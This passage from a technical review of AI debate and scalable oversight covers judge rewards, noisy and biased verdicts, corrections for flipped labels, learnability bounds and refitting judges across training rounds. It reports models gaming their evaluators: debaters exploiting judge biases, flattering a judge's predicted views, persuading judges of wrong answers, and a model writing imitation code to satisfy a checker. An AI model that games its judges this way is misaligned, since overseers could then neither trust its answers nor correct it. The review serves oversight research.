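| Log-odds of confidence | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Better or worse only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithm puts most weight on improving debates that the target is losing badly. The log-odds put most weight on cases where the judge is nearly certain, and a small calibration error has a large effect there. The reward in Anthropic's 2023 runs was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers, which is another form of the log-odds.

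The researchers trained one model with each reward and had the models debate. The log-odds model beat the model from before DPO training in 76% of debates and the ordinary DPO model in 71%. The log model beat the same two opponents in 79% and 67% of debates. Against the model trained on plain confidence, the log-odds and log models won only 42% and 41%. Using the size of the judge's preference therefore helped a good deal, while the choice among the three formulas mattered less. Because the researchers trained only one model for each reward, the order of the three could be partly luck. They also measured only win rate, so the comparison doesn't show which reward leads to the most accurate verdicts.

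### What the training achieved

The debater began with ordinary fine-tuning on 2,574 speeches from earlier human and GPT-4 debates. It then went through two training rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches. The second round also reused the pairs from the first. After both rounds, the debater beat the fine-tuned version it started from in 82.5% of debates.

Judge accuracy rose 4 points on 433 test questions, a difference of about 17 questions. With a difference that small, the reported p-value of less than one in a million is possible only if the calculation counts each question several times. The p-value is strong evidence of an improvement on these questions, but weaker evidence about new ones. Accuracy trended upward both on questions the starting model could answer and on those it got wrong, so easy questions don't explain the rise.

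Consultancy training, which had not made the judge more accurate, also changed the speeches differently than debate training did. The debaters quoted more of the story after training, but the final consultant quoted 70% less than the starting one, a barely significant drop. About 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with a judge that wasn't used in training, GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. Across checkpoints, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Debaters had apparently learned things that worked on both judges, while consultants had learned things that worked on only one. But both judges were OpenAI models of the same generation and may well have shared weaknesses, so the result is weaker evidence against tricks that would sway any similar model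 than against tricks specific to the judge used in training.

### Refutation seemed to matter little

To see how much refutation contributed, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. The accuracies are averages over all checkpoints.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
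| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, from debaters who have seen each other's openings | 77% |

Most of the advantage over single consultancy came from reading a case for each answer side by side. Letting the debaters respond to each other added at most two points. Debates with one speech per side, where neither debater can reply, produced verdicts just as accurate as debates with two speeches per side. The transcripts contain apparent rebuttals, but either they were weak or the judge ignored them.

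Training against an opponent did seem to make a difference. With one speech per side, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in training. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. Having to beat a rival's speech gives a debater an incentive to find better evidence, even if it never answers the rival directly.

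These were small models arguing about stories, and the value of a reply probably depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage from adding a rebuttal when they used their standard judge. When they weakened the judge by disabling its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, adding a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the trained model more accurate.

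If second speeches rarely affect the verdict, branching is also less efficient than it looks. Two of its three comparisons are between second speeches, and the scores in many of those would differ mainly by chance.

### What repeated votes remove

A judge model that reasons before answering can reach different verdicts on the same transcript. Averaging several of its verdicts makes the reward steadier. Suppose a judge favours the wrong debater with probability 0.6 each time it reads a transcript. With one vote, the reward for that debater is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging eight votes reduces the standard deviation to 0.17, but the mean is still 0.6, so the wrong debater still gets the higher reward on average.

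Taking the majority would be worse, since a majority of nine votes from this judge would favour the wrong debater 73% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues didn't need repeated votes because their judge answered without reasoning first, so the probability it gave to each name was already the average that repeated sampling would approach.

The correlation between votes shows how little new information repetition adds. If the errors of any two votes have correlation ρ, then n votes are worth about

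n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates ρ at 0.944 to 0.972 for repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge, which makes eight votes worth about 1.05 or less. For MiniMax judges, ρ was 0.664 to 0.706, and eight votes would be worth about 1.4.

Using different models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on a language inference task and found an average correlation of 0.391 between them, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), the majority vote of five judge models agreed with human votes no better than the best single judge did.

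If the order of the speeches varies from vote to vote, a preference for the first speaker averages out. Varying the order is worth doing even with good judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. A preference for confident phrasing is harder to remove, because the phrasing stays with the speech whatever the order.

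### When debaters argue for a side they don't hold

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so one side in every debate had to defend a false answer. The assigned answer is part of the prompt x, and both speeches in each training pair defend it. Minimizing the loss can make a model better at arguing for its assigned answer, but the loss never compares defending the true answer with defending the false one. The 2018 proposal relies on that comparison to make debaters choose true answers.

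Assigning answers also affects the comparison between debate and consultancy. Half the time, the consultant must defend a false answer with no opponent to correct it, so the judge hears only a misleading case. Some of the advantage that debate showed in 2024 may therefore come from a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this problem by letting the consultant defend its own answer.

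It might help if models argue less well for claims they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, then had them debate both sides with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four earned higher Elo ratings when defending their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

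Carro and colleagues regard the higher ratings as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever debater defended it, which suggests that it had its own views. A simpler explanation for the ratings is that the debaters tended to share those views, and so won more often when defending their own positions, however well they argued. The study also involved no training, whereas training on assigned sides gives a model practice in defending what it doesn't believe.

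Debaters allowed to choose a side may still argue for views they don't hold. When Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose values conflicted with its stated view, the models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. Without that description, they rarely switched. A reward for winning would encourage debaters to side with the judge whenever they could predict the judge's opinion.

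In proposer and critic debate, the proposer gives its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, but the critic's side is still partly assigned. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the proposer did not get. The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but conceding lowered its reward. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

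## What wrong verdicts do to learning

A wrong verdict trains a debater to give more speeches like one that should have lost. More debates can correct for this if the errors are random, but not if they consistently favour one kind of speech.

### Random flips

Suppose each verdict flips with probability 0.3, whatever the debaters wrote. A speech that would win a share p of its debates before a perfect judge keeps 70% of those wins and gains 30% of its losses, so it now wins

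0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

With a noisy judge, a speech that should win 60% of the time wins 54%, and one that should win 50% still wins 50%. The expected difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, or 0.4 of its original size. The better speech still wins more often, but the number of debates needed to detect this grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the developer needs about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many. For the expected difference to equal two standard errors, each speech needs roughly 200 debates with a perfect judge and 1,250 with the noisy one.

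When a proposer defends an answer against a critic, the judge may accept wrong answers and reject correct ones at different rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic checkers and gives the general scaling factor as J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers accepted minus the share of correct answers rejected. A judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.5. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below zero the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

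Language models often learn well despite random errors in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the math training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test set, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, at which J = 0.4 and learning should only have slowed. An automatic checker supplied the rewards in these runs, and there were no debates.

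Random errors do more harm when training includes a KL penalty. Multiplying the reward by 0.4 while leaving β unchanged gives the same optimum as multiplying β by 2.5, so the model stays closer to its reference. More debates won't change that, but a developer who knows the flip rate can lower β to compensate.

### A preference that all the judges share

Now suppose judges choose the longer of two equally good speeches 57% of the time. The longer speech will win about 57 of 100 such debates, give or take 5, and about 5,700 of 10,000, give or take 50. The extra debates only make it clearer that length wins, and the algorithm can't distinguish length from merit.

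The figure of 57% is realistic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a model instructed to prefer longer answers matched 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers. Some of the longer answers may really have been better.

Training can amplify such a preference. If a feature raises a speech's log-odds of winning by c, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the model's odds of producing that feature by e^(c/β). A 57% preference corresponds to c = log(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28. A model that starts with equal numbers of long and short speeches would end with 64% long ones at β = 0.5, and 94% at β = 0.1. A similar shift occurred in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), where 60 simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised a model's use of those names from 50%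 to 96%.

Comparing judges with one another doesn't reveal how much they all favour a feature. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can reveal only how much more one annotator favours it than another does. If all annotators favour length equally, their votes are the same as they would be if longer answers were better. Their correction therefore requires the developer to name the feature and decide how often the trained model should produce it. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift in simulated data, but only about half of the lengthening in data from 227 real annotators. Correcting a bias can also go too far. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

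Other shared biases are harder to identify in advance. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and consistent errors directly. They trained small models on arithmetic, again without debate, with an automatic checker that they corrupted in different ways. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B.

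| What the checker got wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% |
| It accepted half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| It accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| It accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The model mostly kept reasoning properly and just added the word when it was "Certainly", but with "python" it learned to write imitation code that ended in an arbitrary number. Another consistent error, accepting wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, did less harm. Most runs only slowed down, because the models seldom learned to hit the range. A general preference for longer speeches would probably be easier to satisfy.

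### Correcting for wrong labels

If errors are random and their rate ε is known, a modified loss can remove the bias they cause. Let A be the DPO loss when training treats speech y₀ as the winner, and B the loss when it treats y₁ as the winner. For a verdict in favour of y₀, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

[(1 − ε)A − εB]/(1 − 2ε),

and they swap A and B for a verdict in favour of y₁. If y₀ is really better, the judge chooses it with probability 1 − ε, and the average loss is

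[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)A − εB) + ε((1 − ε)B − εA)]/(1 − 2ε) = A,

which is the loss without any flips. The lost information doesn't come back, though. Their bound on the remaining error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), so 30% flips again require 6.25 times as much data.

Newer methods adjust each comparison separately. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give less weight to labels that the model being trained strongly contradicts. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference data with randomly flipped labels, and also tested *PLC-DPO* (2026), which mixes each label with its reverse. A reward model then compared each method's outputs with those of ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two are equally good.

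| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Correction for the known flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

It isn't clear that the newer methods beat ordinary DPO by identifying wrong labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance, and both methods did better than ordinary DPO even when no labels were flipped.

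It is also hard to tell from a single verdict whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues show that if reliable judges would split 70 to 30 between two answers, even the best possible test for a flipped label would be wrong 30% of the time, assuming flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand. In their simulations, reliability weights removed just over half of the extra error caused by random flips, but only just over a quarter when flips depended on a feature of the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison, which helps only if the developer has correctly modelled what makes judges err.

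### Learning from verdicts alone

These corrections treat each comparison as a separate measurement. But debaters also have to discover which arguments work on the judge, and they use earlier verdicts to choose what to try next. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as online learning, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and improves as it goes. The work is purely mathematical, and its judge is a function rather than a person or a language model.

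The judge v reads a question and a transcript and returns 0 or 1. For every question, there is exactly one answer that the proposer can force, meaning that with the right arguments the judge returns it whatever the critic replies. That answer counts as correct. With one speech each, it is the only y for which

∃p ∀r: v(x, p, r) = y,

where x is the question, p the proposer's argument and r the critic's reply.

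The debaters know a set V of possible judges, but not which one they face. For each question, the proposer names an answer, the two debaters argue, and the judge returns a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. A mistake is a debate in which the proposer names a wrong answer. Even a faultless judge can return the wrong verdict if the proposer argues badly, so the debaters can't always tell when they have made a mistake.

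Lechner and colleagues begin with cooperating debaters, who act as one learner and choose both the answer and all the arguments. To measure how hard a set of judges is to learn, imagine an adversary who picks the questions and the verdicts. Every verdict must leave at least one judge in V that fits all the verdicts so far. At the end, the adversary chooses whichever remaining judge makes the most of the learner's answers wrong. The debate learning dimension d is the number of mistakes the adversary can guarantee against the best possible learner:

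d = sup_T min_q max_h m(h, q).

Here T is the adversary's plan for responding to every possible move, q is a course of play under that plan, h is an answer key that still fits the verdicts, and m(h, q) counts the learner's wrong answers under that key. When no verdicts are wrong, d equals the lowest mistake limit that a deterministic learner can guarantee. The optimal learner counts its past mistakes under every answer key that is still possible, then chooses the answer and transcript with the lowest worst-case total of past and future mistakes.

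For example, suppose there is one question and 20 possible arguments. Either one argument works and the correct answer is 1, or none works and the correct answer is 0. The judge returns 1 only if a debater uses the working argument. Each debate tests two arguments, so ten debates test them all. A learner that alternates between answering 1 and 0 during those debates makes at most five mistakes, whichever answer is correct. No learner can guarantee fewer, so d = 5.

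Suppose the adversary can falsify k verdicts and returns 0 the first k times the learner uses the working argument. The learner then has to try every argument k + 1 times to be sure, which takes 10(k + 1) debates. A learner that alternates between answers can now make up to 5(k + 1) mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a set of judges like this one on which k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d.

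They also prove that cooperating debaters can always keep their mistakes within a constant factor of this. Their method runs 4k copies of the optimal learner. The proposer gives the answer that most copies favour, while one randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments and alone learns the verdict. At most k copies ever receive a false verdict. When the majority answer is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those are uncorrupted, meaning they have received only true verdicts. The chosen copy is therefore both wrong and uncorrupted at least a quarter of the time. Each uncorrupted copy can make at most d mistakes on the debates whose verdicts it sees, so this can happen at most 4kd times. The expected total is therefore at most four times that, or 16kd mistakes.

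In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after every prediction, and wrong labels do less damage. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, show that with k wrong labels the best expected number of mistakes is

k + Θ(√(kL) + L),

where L is the corresponding measure of difficulty, the Littlestone dimension, and Θ hides constant factors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong and L = 10. Ignoring those factors, the learner makes about 1,100 mistakes, an error rate of 1.1%, and the rate approaches the 1% noise rate as learning continues. In debate with d = 10, the same number of wrong verdicts can cause on the order of 10,000 mistakes, and the error rate may never approach the noise rate.

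Another example shows how weak arguments and judging errors add up. The correct answer is the same for every question. Three of the four possible transcripts for each question lead the judge to the correct answer, and the fourth leads to the wrong one. Debaters who argue at random see the correct answer in 75% of verdicts, so by following the majority they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the adversary sets a randomly chosen third of the verdicts to the wrong answer, the correct answer appears in only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of them. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters answer wrongly half the time for as long as the adversary keeps this up.

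### Opposed and cooperating debaters

In actual debate training, the debaters compete, so the critic loses whenever the verdict matches the proposer's answer. Suppose we rank critics by how many debates they lose in the worst case. Against a proposer that always names the correct answer and argues for it perfectly, every critic loses every time. All critics therefore tie, including one that never objects.

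Lechner and colleagues propose regret as a better objective. The critic's regret is the number of debates it lost minus the number it could not have won. The proposer's regret is its number of losses, since a proposer that knew how the judge decides would never lose. The number of wrong answers the proposer gives is at most the sum of the two regrets. To see this, let T be the number of debates and U the number that the critic could not have won. Each debate has exactly one loser, so the two debaters' losses add up to T and their regrets add up to T − U. The proposer's answer is correct in all U debates that the critic could not have won, so at most T − U of its answers are wrong.

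An example shows why this matters. The same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer can use argument A or B. One argument is decisive, so the judge returns the correct answer whatever the critic replies. After the other argument, the judge adopts whichever answer the critic supports. Either answer may be correct and either argument may be decisive, so there are four possible judges. Suppose the answer is yes and A is decisive.

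| Proposer's choice | If the critic always objects | If the critic always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, argument A | Proposer wins | Proposer wins |
| No, argument A | Proposer loses | Proposer loses |
| Yes, argument B | Proposer loses | Proposer wins |
| No, argument B | Proposer loses | Proposer wins |

The proposer picks one of the four combinations at random, keeps it as long as it wins, and discards it after a loss. Against a critic that always objects, only the first combination never loses. The proposer finds it after 1.5 losses on average, and on average one of those losses involves a wrong answer.

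Against a critic that always agrees, "No, argument B" also wins every time, so the proposer may never give it up. The proposer picks this combination first with probability ¼. With probability ¼ × ⅓ = 1/12, it starts with "No, argument A", loses, and then picks "No, argument B" from the remaining three. In total, the proposer settles on the wrong answer a third of the time. Ranking critics by regret rules this critic out, but ranking them by their worst-case losses does not.

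Ordinary debate training is less exposed to this problem than the example suggests, because it rewards critics for each win rather than for their worst-case record. A critic that always agreed would soon learn that objecting earns more reward, as the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study did.

However, regret does not always help opposed debaters. In another example, one special question can recur, and the judge always returns its correct answer whatever the debaters argue. The correct answer to every other question is 0, but for each new question the proposer must guess again which of two arguments will withstand the critic. Cooperating debaters answer 0 on the ordinary questions and learn the special answer from a single verdict, so they make at most one mistake.

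An opposed proposer can't avoid losing half of the ordinary debates in the worst case. A proposer that also guesses at random on the special question forever has the same worst-case regret, so it still counts as optimal. If only the special question comes up, this proposer is wrong half the time. The theorem shows only that opposed debaters can fail in this way, since a proposer that remembered the verdict on the special question would do well.

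Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperating models deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the correct answer, and debate training is meant for models that may not. If developers rewarded both models for reaching agreement, neither would have an incentive to expose the other's errors.

### How far the theory applies to language models

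The bound proportional to kd depends on an adversary that places wrong verdicts where they do the most damage, and random flips do much less. In the example with 20 arguments, if each verdict flipped independently with probability 0.3, testing each argument a fixed number of times would identify the one that works with high confidence, however many wrong verdicts accumulated later. In the example with four transcripts, if each verdict flipped independently with probability one third, 7/12 (58%) of the verdicts would still give the correct answer, so the majority would eventually be right.

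A consistent bias is closer to the worst case. If a judge always overlooks one kind of argument, repetition doesn't help, and the number of wrong verdicts grows with the length of training. The 16kd guarantee then soon becomes useless, because it is better than random guessing only if 16kd is less than T/2, which for d = 10 means that fewer than about 0.3% of verdicts are wrong. Even the most accurate group of human judges described earlier was wrong 12% of the time, though not all of those errors would count towards k, which excludes errors caused by a debater with the correct answer arguing badly.

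Nobody has estimated d for a language model and a human judge. The theory assumes that the debaters know the set of possible judges and can reason about all of them, whereas a real model starts with vague but extensive knowledge of how people respond to arguments. That knowledge could greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Judges in actual training also often give more than a yes or no. A stated confidence or a share of several votes could show that an argument partly worked. Whether such feedback would improve the bounds is an open question.

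The guarantee of at most 16kd mistakes also applies only to cooperating debaters. The lower bound covers every pair of strategies, so it applies to opposed debaters too, but no theorem yet limits how much wrong verdicts can harm their learning.

Opposing debaters might even cause the judge's errors to fall where an adversary would put them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions that people often get wrong. A judge who is reliable on ordinary questions could then be unreliable in the debates that matter. Automatic verifiers have a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi describe one whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger.

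The institute's post suggests letting the critic overrule a small fraction ε of the human judgments on which a debate depends. With ideal play, the proposer could then win only with an argument that would still hold if any fraction ε of those judgments were wrong. But the developer must choose which questions to measure ε on. Ordinary questions would miss errors concentrated in unusual debates, and to use the questions that trained debaters raise, the developer would need to know how often people are wrong about them.

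## What to carry over from one training round to the next

At the start of each new training round, a developer must decide which verdicts from earlier rounds to train on, whether to refit the judge model or freeze it, and which earlier checkpoint to start the debaters from. No published experiment appears to compare these options for debaters over several rounds. The closest evidence comes from ordinary RLHF, in which a model writes single answers and has no opponent.

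### A simulation of four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small chat model of 410 million parameters over repeated rounds of RLHF. They compared ways of combining preference data from different rounds, ways of combining successive reward models, and ways of choosing the chat model's starting weights. They refitted the reward model in every round, so the experiment doesn't compare refitting with freezing. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. Each round had the same steps:

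1. The current chat model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The simulated human picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers either added these comparisons to those from earlier rounds or used them alone.
4. They fitted a new reward model, usually of only 70 million parameters, to the comparisons. It always began from the same initial weights.
5. They chose starting weights for the chat model.
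6. They trained the chat model for 6,000 steps to score well with the small reward model, with a KL penalty.

They ran each method for four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one setting that had four seeds. Because the simulated human could score any answer, they could detect what they call over-optimisation, where the chat model's score from the small reward model rises but its score from the simulated human does not. The counterpart in debate is judge exploitation.

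In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the chat model had drifted from its starting point by a KL divergence of about 200 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). After four rounds, methods that restarted the chat model each round kept the true score positive even at that distance. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Part of the problem was not visible in the average scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from the two reward models and found that the mismatch grew within each round as the chat model drifted further.

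More rounds might not close the gap. The process would settle if training the chat model against the reward model, then refitting the reward model, produced the same reward model again. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the chat model's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because slightly different rewards can lead to very different behaviour.

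### Old and new verdicts

The latest verdicts concern debates like those the judge model will score next, while older verdicts show how human judges ruled on differences between debaters that no longer occur. Suppose debaters often invented quotations in the first round and human judges voted against them for it, so that by the third round they had stopped. A judge model fitted only to the third round's verdicts would see no example of a debater losing for inventing a quotation. It may then fail to penalize invented quotations, and the debaters can start using them again.

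In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, most clearly when the chat model had drifted between 50 and 200 nats. A mixture of old and new comparisons, cut down to the size of a single round, did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. This suggests that the pool helped mainly because it was larger. By the fourth round it held 4,000 comparisons, while the other two sets held 1,000 each. The researchers did not test 4,000 fresh comparisons against 4,000 pooled ones, so it is unclear whether old verdicts would still help a developer who can collect more new ones.

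Pooling may also be riskier with people than it was in the simulation. The simulated human applied the same standard in every round, so a comparison from the first round was as reliable as one from the fourth.

Old verdicts are safer to reuse for training the judge model than for training the debaters. The judge model learns to predict the winner from a complete transcript, so an old transcript with its verdict remains a valid example however much the debaters have changed. A debater learns which speeches win, and that depends on the opponent. Suppose an opening with a subtle flaw won 70% of its debates in the first round because opponents missed the flaw. Against current opponents it might win 40%, but training on the old scores would still reinforce it. Arnesen and colleagues took this risk when they restarted their debater and trained it on speeches from both rounds. A developer can avoid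 it by using old transcripts only to fit the judge model and generating new debates to train the debaters.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes refitting the reward model to the old labeled comparisons instead of collecting new labels, with more weight on comparisons the current model would be likely to produce. The paper shows that standard RLHF may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data, because the reward model's training data come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, refitting led to a higher final reward than standard training.

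Simple weights of this kind become erratic for long outputs. If the current debater makes each of the 200 tokens in a speech just 5% more probable than the old debater did, the speech's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Reweighting also can't provide a verdict on an argument that no earlier debater made.

### Freezing the judge model

A frozen judge model needs no further labels for training. It also makes win rates easier to compare across rounds, since a debater's improvement against an old checkpoint can't come from a change in the judge's weights. But any mistake in a frozen judge lasts the whole run, so the debaters have every round to find it.

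Kenton and colleagues froze their judge and relied on the critic to point out errors the judge would otherwise miss. They think this approach is more likely to keep up with more capable models than updating the reward model is, because it uses the capable model itself to help the judge. Their experiment didn't include an updated judge, so it didn't test this claim.

A judge's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the proposer's solutions changed. A developer therefore has to keep measuring a frozen judge's accuracy on a probe set.

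### Refitting the judge with known answers

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment in which the judge learned from correct answers while the debater trained against it. All the models were versions of Claude 2, which is now several generations old. The debater wrote one argument for each of two answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. A second, "blind" judge received the same training but saw only the question and the two answers.

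The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training.

| Training step | Judge | Blind judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

The blind judge could memorise answers to the 1,586 training questions, but this didn't help it answer new ones. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the other judge's improvement, which probably came from learning to evaluate arguments. The 4.6-point rise is about 23 questions out of 500, so its exact size is uncertain.

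The improvement doesn't seem to come from better debaters. Each figure for the judge averages over debates by weaker and stronger debaters, and no version of the judge was clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. This is why Arnesen and colleagues could write in 2024 that earlier debate training had not significantly raised judge accuracy. Training the judge made it less vulnerable to a skill gap between the two sides.

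In Anthropic's initial runs, which did not train the judge, debaters defending a wrong answer learned to begin by conceding that the right one might seem correct "at first glance", and then to claim that a closer look favoured their own. This stopped when Anthropic trained the judge in parallel with the debaters.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study on grade-school mathematics, gives evidence that refitting can make a judge harder to fool over several rounds. The researchers trained a large model to write correct or incorrect solutions, as instructed, and to make both convincing to a smaller judge model. The judge saw one solution at a time, so this was closer to consultancy than to debate. At the start of each round, the researchers trained a new judge on a mixture of solutions from the original model and from earlier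 rounds, labelled using the known answers. They then reset the large model to its original weights and trained it against that judge, so only the judge's training data changed from round to round.

To test the judges, the researchers trained separate attackers to fool them. Against judges with a hundredth of the large model's pretraining compute, attackers succeeded only in the first round. Judges with a thousandth of that compute remained vulnerable for several more rounds, and training became unstable when judges had only a ten-thousandth. A judge as large as the model it judged did not become more robust, possibly because the large model could more easily predict the judge's mistakes.

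Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version in which the large model earned its reward only by convincing the judge, much as a debater does. The model's accuracy still collapsed in the early rounds, but in later rounds the collapse generally took more training steps to appear. Against some judges, the model eventually completed all 8,000 steps allowed without a collapse.

People took no part in this training, but some checked the solutions afterwards, with a limit of 45 seconds each. In the main version, they judged the model's honest solutions more accurately in later rounds. In the version that rewarded only convincingness, their accuracy did not change significantly, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

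The order of training also matters. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proves that this kind of game has bad solutions if the persuader commits to a strategy before the judge does. For example, the persuader could say the same thing whether or not its answer is right, leaving the judge to guess. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained the judge first in each round. The 2021 paper also reports that judges trained only with cooperative persuaders were easy to deceive, so a judge's training data should include attempts to mislead it.

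### How refitting can go wrong

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that retraining a reward model can fail even when every new label is correct. In a small simulation, a model adjusted ten numbers to get as close as it could to a target. The researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model, a small neural network, on the true scores of the 50 most recent attempts. The model first moved towards the target, then drifted away towards attempts that the reward model overrated. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true scores, and a larger one helped substantially. For debate, this suggests that retraining on fresh verdicts won't fix a judge model that is too weak to tell good arguments from bad ones.

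Gauthier and colleagues propose adjusting the reward according to how the latest refit changed it:

r_t(y) + γ[r_t(y) − r_(t−1)(y)].

Here r_t and r_(t−1) are the current and previous reward models, y is an output, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. If refitting has just lowered an output's score, the old score was probably too high and the new one may still be, so the adjustment lowers it a little further.

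They tested a version for pairwise comparisons on a chat model with 1 billion parameters, using another model in place of human judges. A third model compared the results with those of standard repeated RLHF on 817 questions. The adjusted method had a modest advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. A version that could consult the simulated human when choosing which outputs to reinforce did better, with 440 wins and 256 losses. A developer who refits a debate judge already has the judge's old and new versions, so the adjustment that doesn't require this consultation would be easy to try.

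### Where the new labels come from

In all of these experiments, something other than the judge model supplied the labels. A judge model can't correct its mistakes by training on its own verdicts. Suppose it gives debater A a 60% chance of being right. Training it to predict 60%, which it already predicts, changes nothing. Training it to predict its own choice, A, pushes the figure towards 100% whether or not A is right. The corrections have to come from known answers, from people who read the new debates, or from a stronger model, though the developer would then need some other reason to trust that model.

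Training the judge on known answers can correct biases that people share, but only some questions have known answers, and the judge may not apply what it learns to the rest. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a successor to Kirchner and colleagues' method, has one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the judge, but the judge's training still requires known answers.

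The questions used to fit the judge should also differ from those the debaters practise on. Otherwise the judge can memorise the answers and reward the right side without weighing the arguments. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by giving the judge and the large model separate halves of the training problems. A developer needs a third group of questions for the probe set.

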